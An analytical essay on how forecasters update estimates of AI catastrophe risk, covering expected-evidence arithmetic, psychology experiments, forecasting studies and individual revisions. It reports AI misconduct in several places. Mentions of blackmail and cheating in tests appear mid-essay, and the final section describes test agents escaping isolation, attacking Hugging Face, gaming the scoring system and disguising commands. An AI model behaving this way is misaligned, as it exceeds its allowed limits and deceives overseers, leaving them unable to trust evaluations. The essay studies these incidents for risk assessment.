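The rule fixes the average of the possible new estimates, but not the size of each change. If the forecaster gives the team a 60% chance of refuting A, refutation contributes 0.6 × 13%, or 7.8 points, to an average that must be 20%. The other 12.2 points must come from the 40% of cases in which A survives, so the estimate in those cases is 12.2/0.4, or 30.5%. A's entry rises from 8% to 20%, while the rest of the risk falls slightly, from 12 points to about 10.5.

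| Chance of a refutation | Estimate after a refutation | Estimate if the argument survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 21% |
| 60% | 13% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 15% | 65% |

In the top row, the team was unlikely to succeed whether or not A was real, so its failure is little evidence about A. In the bottom row, the forecaster will probably become somewhat less worried but has a one in ten chance of becoming far more worried. Such a forecaster could make many small downward updates and a rare large upward one without making any mistake. Garfinkel's imagined person, who expects to worry less after studying a speculative danger, is in the same position.

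The starting estimate also limits how far it can move in each direction. An estimate of 20% can fall by at most 20 points but can rise by up to 80. An estimate of 95% can rise by only 5 points, so a confident pessimist should expect small rises and an occasional large fall.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith says that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their estimate will grow to x times its present size. If a forecaster at 20% thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 40%, those cases alone would contribute 24 percentage points to the average of their possible future estimates, which must equal 20%. The same limit applies to the probability of safety, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%, because that drop would raise their probability of safety from 0.01% to 1%.

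A reader of Carlsmith's essay applied this limit to people whose estimates keep swinging. A forecaster at 20% should see at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of rising and falling this way ten times should therefore be less than 0.5%. If someone expects to alternate between hope and gloom for the next year, those swings probably reflect their moods.

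### When unequal steps are justified

Updates can reasonably be larger in one direction when the evidence is unequal, as when a refutation is likely but would lower the estimate only slightly. They can also be unequal because any one of several mechanisms would be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the running example, showing that A can't operate lowers the estimate by 7 points, because B, C and the catch-all remain, while showing that A is certain to cause a catastrophe would raise it by 80 points, to 100%. The larger step doesn't indicate bias, because the forecaster gives it at most an 8% chance of happening.

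Sources can also be more reliable in one direction than the other. Suppose a company tests its own model, which has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The company would rather find nothing, so it reports a serious fault only half the time if the model is dangerous, and 5% of the time if it is safe. A report of a fault should raise the probability of danger from 20% to 71%, while silence should lower it only to about 12%. The opposite is true of a researcher who has spent years warning about a danger. Another warning from that person is weak evidence, much weaker than an admission that the danger isn't real.

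These steps still average out to the starting figure. In the company's case, there is a 14% chance of a reported fault and an 86% chance of silence, and the two resulting estimates, weighted by those chances, average 20%. A forecaster can distrust reassurance from an interested party as long as they remember that silence was the likely outcome and still lower the estimate a little when no fault is reported.

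### How bias gets in

Yudkowsky illustrates the opposite case with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court treated both a bad life and a good one as proof of an accused woman's guilt, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison also counted against her. Anyone who watched a single trial saw only one of the two inferences, and it might have looked reasonable. Spee had heard many confessions and could see that the court would have reached the same verdict whatever she did.

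A forecaster makes this mistake by treating bad behaviour by an AI system as evidence that AI is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that the system is hiding something. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20%, expects a new model to misbehave in tests with a probability of 25%, and would raise the estimate to 30% if it did. Good behaviour must then lower the estimate to 16.7%. The possibility that the model is hiding something only makes this fall smaller than it would otherwise be.

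Counting survivals and ignoring refutations has a similar effect. If the forecaster in the running example goes up to 30.5% when A survives but stays at 20% when the team refutes it, the average result is 24.2%. Before the investigation begins, the forecaster can already expect it to raise the estimate by about four points. A sceptic who accepts the refutation but ignores a survival would move the other way, to an average of 15.8%.

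People can also set a higher standard for evidence they don't like. Carlsmith remembers hearing someone who worried about AI say in 2018, roughly, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". He grants that the person was speaking casually, but says that evidence doesn't work like that. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues complains that sceptics do the reverse, dismissing experiments that demonstrate dangerous behaviour because the setting is artificial. Artificial experiments do deserve less weight, but that should apply equally when they show good behaviour.

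The hardest bias to catch is changing the claim after the result. Suppose someone predicts that AI systems will resist being switched off, the systems comply, and the person revises the prediction to say that *sufficiently capable* systems will resist. If the person meant that all along, the behavior of weaker systems was never evidence either way, and the person shouldn't have been ready to cite resistance by those systems as support.

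### Probability and precaution

Some people who seem to update in only one direction are really being cautious. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of catastrophe, and people consider its drawbacks as bad as a 2% chance of catastrophe. The safeguard is then worth having whenever the risk is above 4%. A forecaster whose estimate falls from 5% to 3% should stop supporting it, but one whose estimate falls from 20% to 13% should keep supporting it, even though they now think the risk is lower.

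High stakes justify precautions at fairly low probabilities, but they don't make the catastrophe more likely. A forecaster who keeps the estimate at 20% because being wrong would be terrible counts the stakes twice, once in the probability and again when deciding what to do.

Arguments about AI risk often mix up how likely a catastrophe is with what to do about it. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by saying that some specific risks from AI are concerning, but that this is very different from concluding that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. In a line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that building a superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia. That may well be true, and it counts against Barnett and colleagues' further claim that the case for doom is a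 poor guide for public policy. But it doesn't defend the near-certainty they were criticizing. S.K.'s argument is a reason to oppose building superintelligence, but not to raise a 20% estimate of the risk.

### Waiting for evidence one already expects

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about people who update too late. He noticed that each time a company released a better AI model, many people who hadn't been worried about AI became much more worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them. If they had expected models to improve at about that rate, their estimates should already have reflected most of that worry.

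He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). But because the model is a long way off and hard to picture, they guess that they would put the risk at only 20% if it were scary smart, which gives 18% today. When the model arrives and is as impressive as they expected, they jump to 50%.

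The inconsistency could cost them money. While still at 18%, they would happily agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, since they expect it to be worth $20 by then. When the time comes, they value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30. (It is hard to see how anyone would collect, but the example shows that the two estimates don't fit together.)

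Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 5% estimate from 2021 included a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by 2070, which implied that he would expect to put the risk at about 8% if he faced such systems. When he imagined billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realized he would be more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest.

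Sceptics can also wait too long to raise their estimates. Someone might say that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand until the argument appears in a journal such as *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper in the next decade, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. A person with that estimate must think there is less than a one in fifty thousand chance of ever reaching 1%. If one impressive model could raise their estimate that far, they must have thought such a model almost impossible. Thorstad has since called even that figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all.

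The direction of an update can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that reading the newspaper will make them slightly more confident. People should usually expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so most sceptics about AI risk should expect to worry less as time passes.

There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the people on board, so their chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to arrive, and probably safe, can expect to become more worried as it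 gets closer. But the increase is only from 8% to 10%. If the passengers' estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears, either they have learned something else or their earlier estimate was wrong.

The rule applies to changes that people expect to come from learning something, and they may expect their feelings to change for other reasons. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but who shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. People also forget things, and in *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) amends the principle of deferring to one's future self to cover cases where that self has lost information.

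An old estimate may also have been a bad one, in which case a forecaster has no reason to stay close to it. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster's update from 2026, attributes a modest part of an increase to new evidence and most of it to a change in the forecasting model, which had given too little weight to the forecaster's own analysis. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't forbid such corrections, and Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number. Recording which part of a change came from evidence is still useful, because otherwise a forecaster can describe every inconvenient jump as a correction.

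### The charge that the case for doom can't be tested

Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a view that nothing could count against. They call it unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. Besides the complaint that the pair explain everything afterwards, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what today's training methods produce, so their theory should have testable consequences for today's models.
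2. If it only makes predictions about superintelligent systems, it is unfalsifiable in practice.
3. Millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train models to seem friendly, but one could explain away anybody's good behaviour like that.
5. Engineers normally make a technology safe by fixing the problems in each version, and language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

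The opening demand is reasonable, but a theory about today's methods can predict trouble only under conditions that haven't arisen yet. A commenter on the essay argues that logical reasoning is also evidence, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. For instance, a person can already work out how an AI system might deceive its trainers, even if current systems couldn't do it. This shows that the strategy is possible, but whether training will produce a system that uses it depends on how training works, which logic alone can't establish.

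The absence of murderous plots is weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. S.K. objects that a model too weak to take over has no reason to try, an objection Garriga-Alonso also faced. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also describes today's systems as incapable of causing a loss of control. Pessimists and optimists therefore both expect no takeover attempts yet. Garriga-Alonso's answer, that a plot should still show up in a model's written reasoning, remains partly convincing.

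Conservation of expected evidence also applies to the critics. Axios mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble the rogue agents people fear. If the absence of such incidents counted against the theory in 2025, these incidents must count in its favour to the extent that they resemble what it predicts.

The fourth step compares a friendly AI to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The colleague might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. This is a good reply to someone who infers hidden malice from friendliness. But we trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, and very few of them poison cookies. We have no comparable record of what AI systems want. And if the office had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of the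 colleague's character. Training similarly selects for friendly behavior in AI models, so their friendliness is weak evidence of good motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares are committed to at least that much, because they cite blackmail and cheating by AI models as signs of strange drives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that models have such drives, and that a certain kind of misconduct has a 10% chance of appearing in tests if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Seeing the misconduct should raise the probability of strange drives to 67%, while not seeing it should lower the probability only to 49%. It is therefore coherent to treat misconduct as important evidence and friendliness as nearly uninformative, but not to claim that friendliness is no evidence at all.

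The way the two sides classify the misconduct is harder to defend. When Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", Barnett and colleagues saw a human failing, since Hitler was human. S.K. saw something alien, since almost no person would react that way to an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. S.K. also mentions that some models have an obsession with spirals that nobody can easily explain. Neither side had said in advance what would count as an alien drive rather than a human one, so both could fit the incident to their theory. The distinction may not matter much for the risk, as another commenter argues that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too.

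The final step, about fixing each version, is evidence that developers can correct the problems they see. Yudkowsky and Soares give their usual answer, that success on weak systems can't replace a test on the first system able to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp boundary between the two kinds of system. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and expect many AI systems to pass through that middle range while people learn from their mistakes. S.K. replies with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems step by step but misses the growing danger because nobody can read their reasoning. A fictional scenario can't show that this will happen, but it does illustrate that the argument for gradual correction depends on problems staying visible while they are still small enough to fix.

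### When two theories predict the same thing

Defenders of the pessimists argue more generally that an observation tests one theory against another. If pessimists and optimists both expect today's models to be mostly friendly, friendly models can't favour either side, and the optimists' theory is just as untested as the pessimists'. The pessimists' predictions have done well against those of people who thought highly capable AI was impossible or centuries away. But that success supports the pessimists' view of how fast AI would improve, which many optimists shared.

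This reply works only if the two sides predicted the same thing with the same confidence. Suppose optimists gave a 90% chance to models as well behaved as today's, while pessimists, whose theory allowed for almost anything, gave it 50%. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely should now favour the optimists by 64% to 36%. A theory that allows for more outcomes is harder to refute, but it gains less support from an outcome that a rival theory predicted more confidently.

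Yudkowsky has correctly argued that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps on the way. We can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, for example, even if we can't predict its shape after ten seconds. But we are sure it will melt because we have seen ice melt many times. Someone who is equally sure about the effects of superintelligence needs a different reason, since no one has observed one.

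*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply that partly agrees with Barnett and colleagues' charge, describes how hard it is to argue with the pessimists. If a critic shows that current models are well behaved, a pessimist can answer that future systems will be different or that the models are only pretending. Tools for reading a model's internal workings might one day rule out pretence, but they wouldn't show what a different kind of system would do. The writer also thinks sceptics have a version of the same problem. Each side expects the other to prove its case, as Garfinkel also noticed, and the writer suspects that most of the difference between the two sides' estimates comes from where they started.

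There may be a deeper reason for the shortage of tests. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. Without taking a position on whether the claim is true, they ask what a mathematical model would need in order to assess the usual argument for it. They give the example of a rocket that points straight at the Moon. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the argument, however accurate it is otherwise.

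For AI, they conclude that an informative model must meet several conditions:

- Things people care about, such as "human" or "harm", can't be simple built-in labels, because the argument depends on their being hard to define.
- The AI must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some possible way around restrictions, such as manipulating others, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

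The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality, and for a rigorous result, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy in it. Each of the other requirements makes the model more complex, which makes that strategy harder to work out. Some variants of poker are simple enough to solve, but they leave out most of what matters, and nobody can solve the real world in full detail. Experiments are the alternative, but they may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would be reckless if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current science might be unable to show whether the risk exists.

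If they are right, the lack of a decisive test is about equally likely in a dangerous world and a safe one, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Their argument gives pessimists a reason for not having better evidence, but it doesn't replace that evidence. It also leaves open that the question might be split into smaller parts that simple models could handle. A result about one part, such as how easily an AI can get around restrictions, could then raise or lower an estimate even if nobody can model the whole.

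### An estimate that no observation could lower

Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 90% says that nothing anyone could observe before superintelligence arrives would lower that figure. By conservation of expected evidence, nothing they think might happen before then can raise it either, because a possible rise has to be balanced by a possible fall. The forecaster can cite an AI system that blackmails its users as support for the 90% only if they accept that a model that had every opportunity to blackmail its users and didn't would have been slightly reassuring.

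The estimate rests entirely on reasoning. It could still be right, since good reasoning can lead to a true conclusion that nobody can yet test, but it should be especially sensitive to objections. If the 90% comes from an argument about how training shapes motives, and someone finds a serious flaw in that argument, there is no record of successful predictions to support the estimate. A forecaster who says that neither observations nor objections could lower the number is reporting an attitude, and other people have no reason to move their own estimates towards the number.

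Similarly, a sceptic who would keep an estimate of almost zero whatever they observed, short of a catastrophe, can't claim that each quiet year confirms their view.

### Writing the update down first

Spee had to hear many confessions to see that every answer led to the same verdict. A forecaster can check their own reasoning for the same flaw by writing down, before a result arrives, what they would conclude from each possible outcome. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists record their predictions in advance.

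For the team investigating mechanism A, the forecaster should first decide what would count as a refutation, what would count as surviving a serious test, and when to stop waiting. Many investigations end without a clear answer, so that needs its own row:

| Outcome | Probability | Estimate afterwards | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team refutes A | 40% | 13% | 5.2 points |
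| The result is unclear | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| A survives a serious test | 20% | 34% | 6.8 points |

The contributions add to 20 points, matching today's estimate. If the forecaster had written 20% in the bottom row as well, the total would be only 17.2. They would then have to decide whether their estimate should be higher if the argument survives, whether it should fall less if the argument is refuted, or whether it should already be 17.2%. Any of these could be right, but the forecaster should choose before learning what the team found.

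## How people and forecasters have actually revised

Few forecasters write out such a table before a result arrives, so outsiders can rarely compare a revision with what the forecaster would have said beforehand. Psychologists can study revision more easily because they control the evidence in their experiments. They can give people a reason to believe something, withdraw it, and measure how much of the belief remains.

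### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked which note in each pair was real. They then told each student that they had got 24, 17 or 10 right, and later explained that these scores were fake and had been assigned at random. Students who had been given a high score still rated their own performance and ability higher than those given a low score did. In a second experiment, students who had only watched someone else do the task also kept their mistaken impressions of that person. A longer explanation, which described how impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited, mostly corrected the participants' views of themselves.

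*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people keep beliefs about the world after learning that the evidence for them was invented. Some participants read about a successful firefighter who took risks and an unsuccessful one who was cautious, and others read the reverse. The researchers then admitted that they had made the firefighters up. Participants still tended to believe in the relationship their cases suggested, although two cases would have been weak evidence even if they had been real. Those who had written an explanation of the relationship held on to the belief more strongly.

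This persistence isn't wholly irrational. Someone who explains why risk-takers make good firefighters may think of a sound reason, such as the need to act before a roof falls in, and the researchers' admission that they invented the evidence doesn't refute it. But other participants thought of reasons for the opposite view, and the two groups disagreed only because they had read different invented evidence.

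Threat arguments about AI are often causal stories, and they seem likely to persist in the same way, though these experiments had nothing to do with AI or catastrophes. Suppose a reader has worked out how an AI system might copy itself to outside computers, earn money and pay people to make a virus. If someone shows that the copying is impossible, the later steps still feel plausible, and the reader may stay almost as worried as before. The fault-tree experiments described earlier also suggest that people give too much weight to whatever a description mentions. Reassuring stories should persist too, so a person who has explained to themselves why an intelligent machine would be kind may go on expecting kindness after the explanation fails.

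### Good news and bad news

Other research suggests that people lower their estimates of risk more readily than they raise them. In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported a study in which 19 volunteers estimated how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each answer, the volunteers saw the average risk for people like them, and later they estimated their own risk again. They moved further towards the average when their first estimate had been above it than when it had been below it.

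If people gave good news about AI risk more weight than bad news, they would lower their estimates too much when a threat argument failed and raise them too little when a new one appeared. But Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this apparent bias towards good news is a statistical artefact, because unbiased people can produce the same pattern.

Suppose two people live healthily and correctly believe that this halves their odds of getting a certain disease. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) One thinks the average risk is 40%, the other thinks it is 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. Each was wrong about the average by 10 points, but the first should lower their own risk estimate by 7.4 points, from 25% to 17.6%, while the second should raise theirs by only 6.5, from 11.1% to 17.6%. An experimenter who expected equal changes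 would mistake the difference for optimism, even though it follows from the arithmetic.

The experiment can also misclassify bad news as good. Someone with a family history of the disease might put the average risk at 20% and their own at 40%. If they then learn that the average is 30%, the experiment counts this as good news because 30% is below 40%, but it should make them more worried because the average is higher than they thought.

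In five experiments, Shah's group found no evidence of optimistic updating once they compared people's revisions with those Bayes' rule required. In 2022 Jason Burton and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern for life events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism can't be the explanation. Sharot and Neil Garrett have defended the original finding, reporting that it survives several corrections. The dispute continues, but the result for neutral events is hard to explain away.

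Even a real bias towards good news would not predict how people respond when a threat argument fails. The volunteers were estimating their own chance of common misfortunes from published averages, and there is no published average for AI catastrophe. The refutation of a threat argument is also good news for most people, but a researcher who has spent ten years on that threat may not welcome it. Belief perseverance could keep someone either alarmed or calm. These experiments are a reason to check for bias in both directions, but they don't justify adjusting somebody else's estimate.

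### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, talked online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

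| Median estimate of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they changed their estimates so little. Many participants also said the changes they did make were unrelated to arguments they heard during the project.

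The participants then looked for *cruxes* (questions whose answers would change their estimates) that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and the participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

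That figure is an average over the possible answers, so one answer can still have a large effect. A question would score about the same if it had a one in ten chance of a "yes", and a "yes" narrowed the gap by 12 points while a "no" changed little. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people who disagree this strongly are unlikely to find one decisive question, because if it existed they would already disagree less.

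The two groups responded to different evidence. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment and alignment research. Refuting a theoretical threat argument should therefore barely change a sceptic's estimate, since the argument contributed little to it. It may change a concerned person's estimate a good deal. For both groups, another highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible deference to people they trust, or they could simply be following one another.

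Part of the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics came from the question's deadline. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would have a severe effect on humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics who learned that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought should therefore move some of their later risk into this century, even without a new argument about how the catastrophe would happen.

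AI did advance quickly after 2023, and a larger panel gives some idea of how forecasters responded. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after first answering the same question. The scale rated credit cards a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their old forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. These figures don't show whether the same people became more afraid of a catastrophe, since a technology can be important without being dangerous.

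The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey did ask about catastrophes, but it ended in June 2026, a month before the most serious incident so far. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If such an event does happen, the median expert saw a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. People who held these forecasts already expected serious accidents, so a single accident should not have moved them much unless it revealed something unexpected about the cause.

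### One estimate in four versions

Some people publish their revisions and their reasoning, but these cases are not a representative sample, because large changes make better headlines than small ones and people rarely publish an article to say their estimate hasn't changed. For example, Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, announced in March 2026 that the economist Noah Smith's estimate "Just Shot Up 10x". Individual cases are still useful for checking whether the evidence a person cites supports the size of their revision.

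The most detailed example comes from Liam Robins, who was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he published his first P(doom) estimate, 2.76%, in June 2025. He soon raised it to 3.38%, and later told Shapira 8%. In August 2026 he explained a much larger increase, to 17.42%, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). Each time he began with a chain of claims, such as that human-level AI is coming soon and that people will fail to align it, and then adjusted the result for considerations the chain left out.

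| When | Result of the chain | Adjustment | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, first version | 30.6% | multiplied by 0.09 | 2.76% |
| June 2025, revised | 37.5% | multiplied by 0.09 | 3.38% |
| July 2025, in conversation | about 38% | multiplied by 0.224 | 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | averaged with 0.88%, which gets 60% of the weight | 17.42% |

In the first revision, Robins cut the chance that AI systems would turn out aligned without any special effort from 40% to 15% after reading a single paper, Anthropic's research on misbehaving AI agents. A cut that large is right only if the paper's results were almost four times as likely without alignment by default as with it. That ratio seems too high for experiments designed to provoke misconduct, since they had a fair chance of finding some either way. The cut had little effect on the final figure only because the next step divided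 the estimate by eleven.

In that step, Robins multiplied the chain's result, 37.5%, by three numbers: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters were not worried, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed calm. Robins called these "Bayes factors". A Bayes factor is how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival, and it should multiply the odds of a hypothesis, not its probability. Multiplying the probability gives 3.4%, while multiplying the odds gives 5.1%, so the mistake lowered the estimate by about a third.

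In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira persuaded Robins to weaken all three adjustments. For the last one, Shapira read out praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book from former national security officials, which Robins said moved him. Such endorsements are weak evidence about what current officials know, but they had little effect on the estimate because that adjustment only went from 0.6 to 0.7. Most of the increase came from weakening the adjustment for superforecasters from 0.2 to 0.4. Shapira was right that a move from 3% to 8% is larger than it looks, but he overstated it by comparing it to a move from 50% to more than 90%. The same change in the odds would move someone from 50% to about 74%.

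By August 2026 Robins had decided that the old adjustments were a mistake. He dropped the adjustment for past predictions of doom, partly because only survivors can check how such predictions turned out. He also dropped the adjustment for calm insiders because he concluded that officials can miss a risk or be afraid to mention it, and that developers may see the danger and carry on anyway. Many developers were also openly worried by then. He switched to a weighted average for superforecasters.

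He attributes most of the increase to the new method. Under that method, the chain from 2025 would have given 15.5%, so about 12 of the 14 points came from the method and about 2 from a year of evidence. Some of that evidence raised his estimate and some lowered it. Rapid progress in AI lowered his probability that human-level AI is far off, from 15% to 5%. Agents that broke into databases while admitting it was wrong helped lower his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness, from 30% to 15%. But he raised his probability that people would catch a dangerous system in time, from 20% to 30%, because serious incidents had alarmed companies and governments before any catastrophe occurred.

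The stated evidence therefore supports a small increase, and the rest depends on how to combine two very different opinions. Robins admits that his 60% weight is largely arbitrary. His choice to average the probabilities is arbitrary too, and matters more. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard method, would have given 4.9% with the same weights. Neither method is obviously right, and the choice between them changes the estimate six times as much as everything he learned that year.

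He trusts superforecasters less because they gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and one did. This is good evidence that they underestimated the speed of AI progress, but weaker evidence about whether fast progress leads to catastrophe. A forecaster could correct for speed alone by using the panel's answers for rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The risk is five times higher with rapid progress, but still far below the 42% from Robins's chain.

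### A new danger from an old acquaintance

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, described raising his estimate of the risk of human extinction through AI over about a month. In the spring of 2025 he had considered it "vanishingly unlikely", and by July he put it at "maybe 3%". The change followed the release of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. At the launch, Musk said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. The model produced antisemitic and violent text, which xAI had trouble stopping.

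If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1%, the odds rose about thirtyfold. To justify that increase, the events of that month would have to be thirty times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. They surely were not, because a careless company and a badly behaved chatbot are quite likely even in a world where humanity survives. Marcus also kept his old reasons for optimism. He thought that people were too resourceful and too widely scattered to wipe out easily, and that Musk had almost no chance of building a billion robots within the decade.

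A better explanation is that Marcus noticed a mechanism he had not counted. He had considered malicious machines and terrorists with homemade weapons, and found neither likely to kill everyone. Now he imagined a very powerful and reckless person putting poorly controlled AI into robots, armies and governments worldwide. That was already possible in the spring and belonged in his catch-all. If 3% is reasonable for it, his estimate was already too low before Grok 4 came out, and the launch only drew his attention to the error.

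### Estimates that fell because of language models

Several people have become less worried because the leading AI systems turned out to be language models. The clearest numerical example is Hubinger's estimate of the danger from text prediction alone, described earlier, which he cut from 5–10% to 1–5%. The size of that change seems about right, because he had named the danger and estimated its probability before the evidence came in.

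*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from 2026, also reports an estimate that fell over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. It compares the somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years spent on alignment so far with the roughly 15,000 to 30,000 it took to make steam engines reasonably safe and the about three and a half million it took to reach the Moon. The essay's guess is that the work is 10–20% done and will probably not be finished before superintelligent AI arrives. Its reasons support a lower estimate than five years ago, but the risk of running out of time limits how low the estimate should go.

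In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Toby Ord gave two reasons why language models affect the case for AI risk. The leading systems of five years earlier were game-playing agents that pursued victory whatever their opponents did, and they had no information about human values. Language models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many moral judgments. They were also not inherently agents, so the classic account of an AI relentlessly pursuing a goal did not directly apply to them. Ord added that people could probably make powerful agents out of them.

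Companies have since built agents from language models, so a forecaster who lowered their estimate partly because the models were not agents should raise it part of the way back. Suppose someone went from 20% to 12%, half because the models were not agents and half because the models had learned from human writing. Now that agents are common, the first reason no longer applies, and the estimate should go back up to about 16%. People seldom make this correction, perhaps because they remember that their estimate fell but forget exactly why.

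Ord also distinguishes between reducing a risk and learning that it was smaller than believed. Estimates of the danger from climate change fell partly because countries cut their expected emissions, and partly because scientists learned that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon is less likely than they had feared. Revisions of AI risk estimates mix the two in the same way. The distinction helps in judging them because a discovery about how language models work will still be true next year, unless the technology changes, but a company's good behaviour may not last.

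### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Platformer reports that OpenAI then gave two researchers from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research access to information about the attack, and that the three published a 91-page report. The researchers found that most of the attacking agents were trying to find out how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Some also disguised the commands they were running.

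This is strong evidence that current agents will break rules and cooperate with one another when that helps them finish a task, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. It also supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the agents gathered access and information as a means to something else. Because the agents were trying to pass a test, it is much weaker evidence that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, which Thorstad had distinguished from the claim that power is useful.

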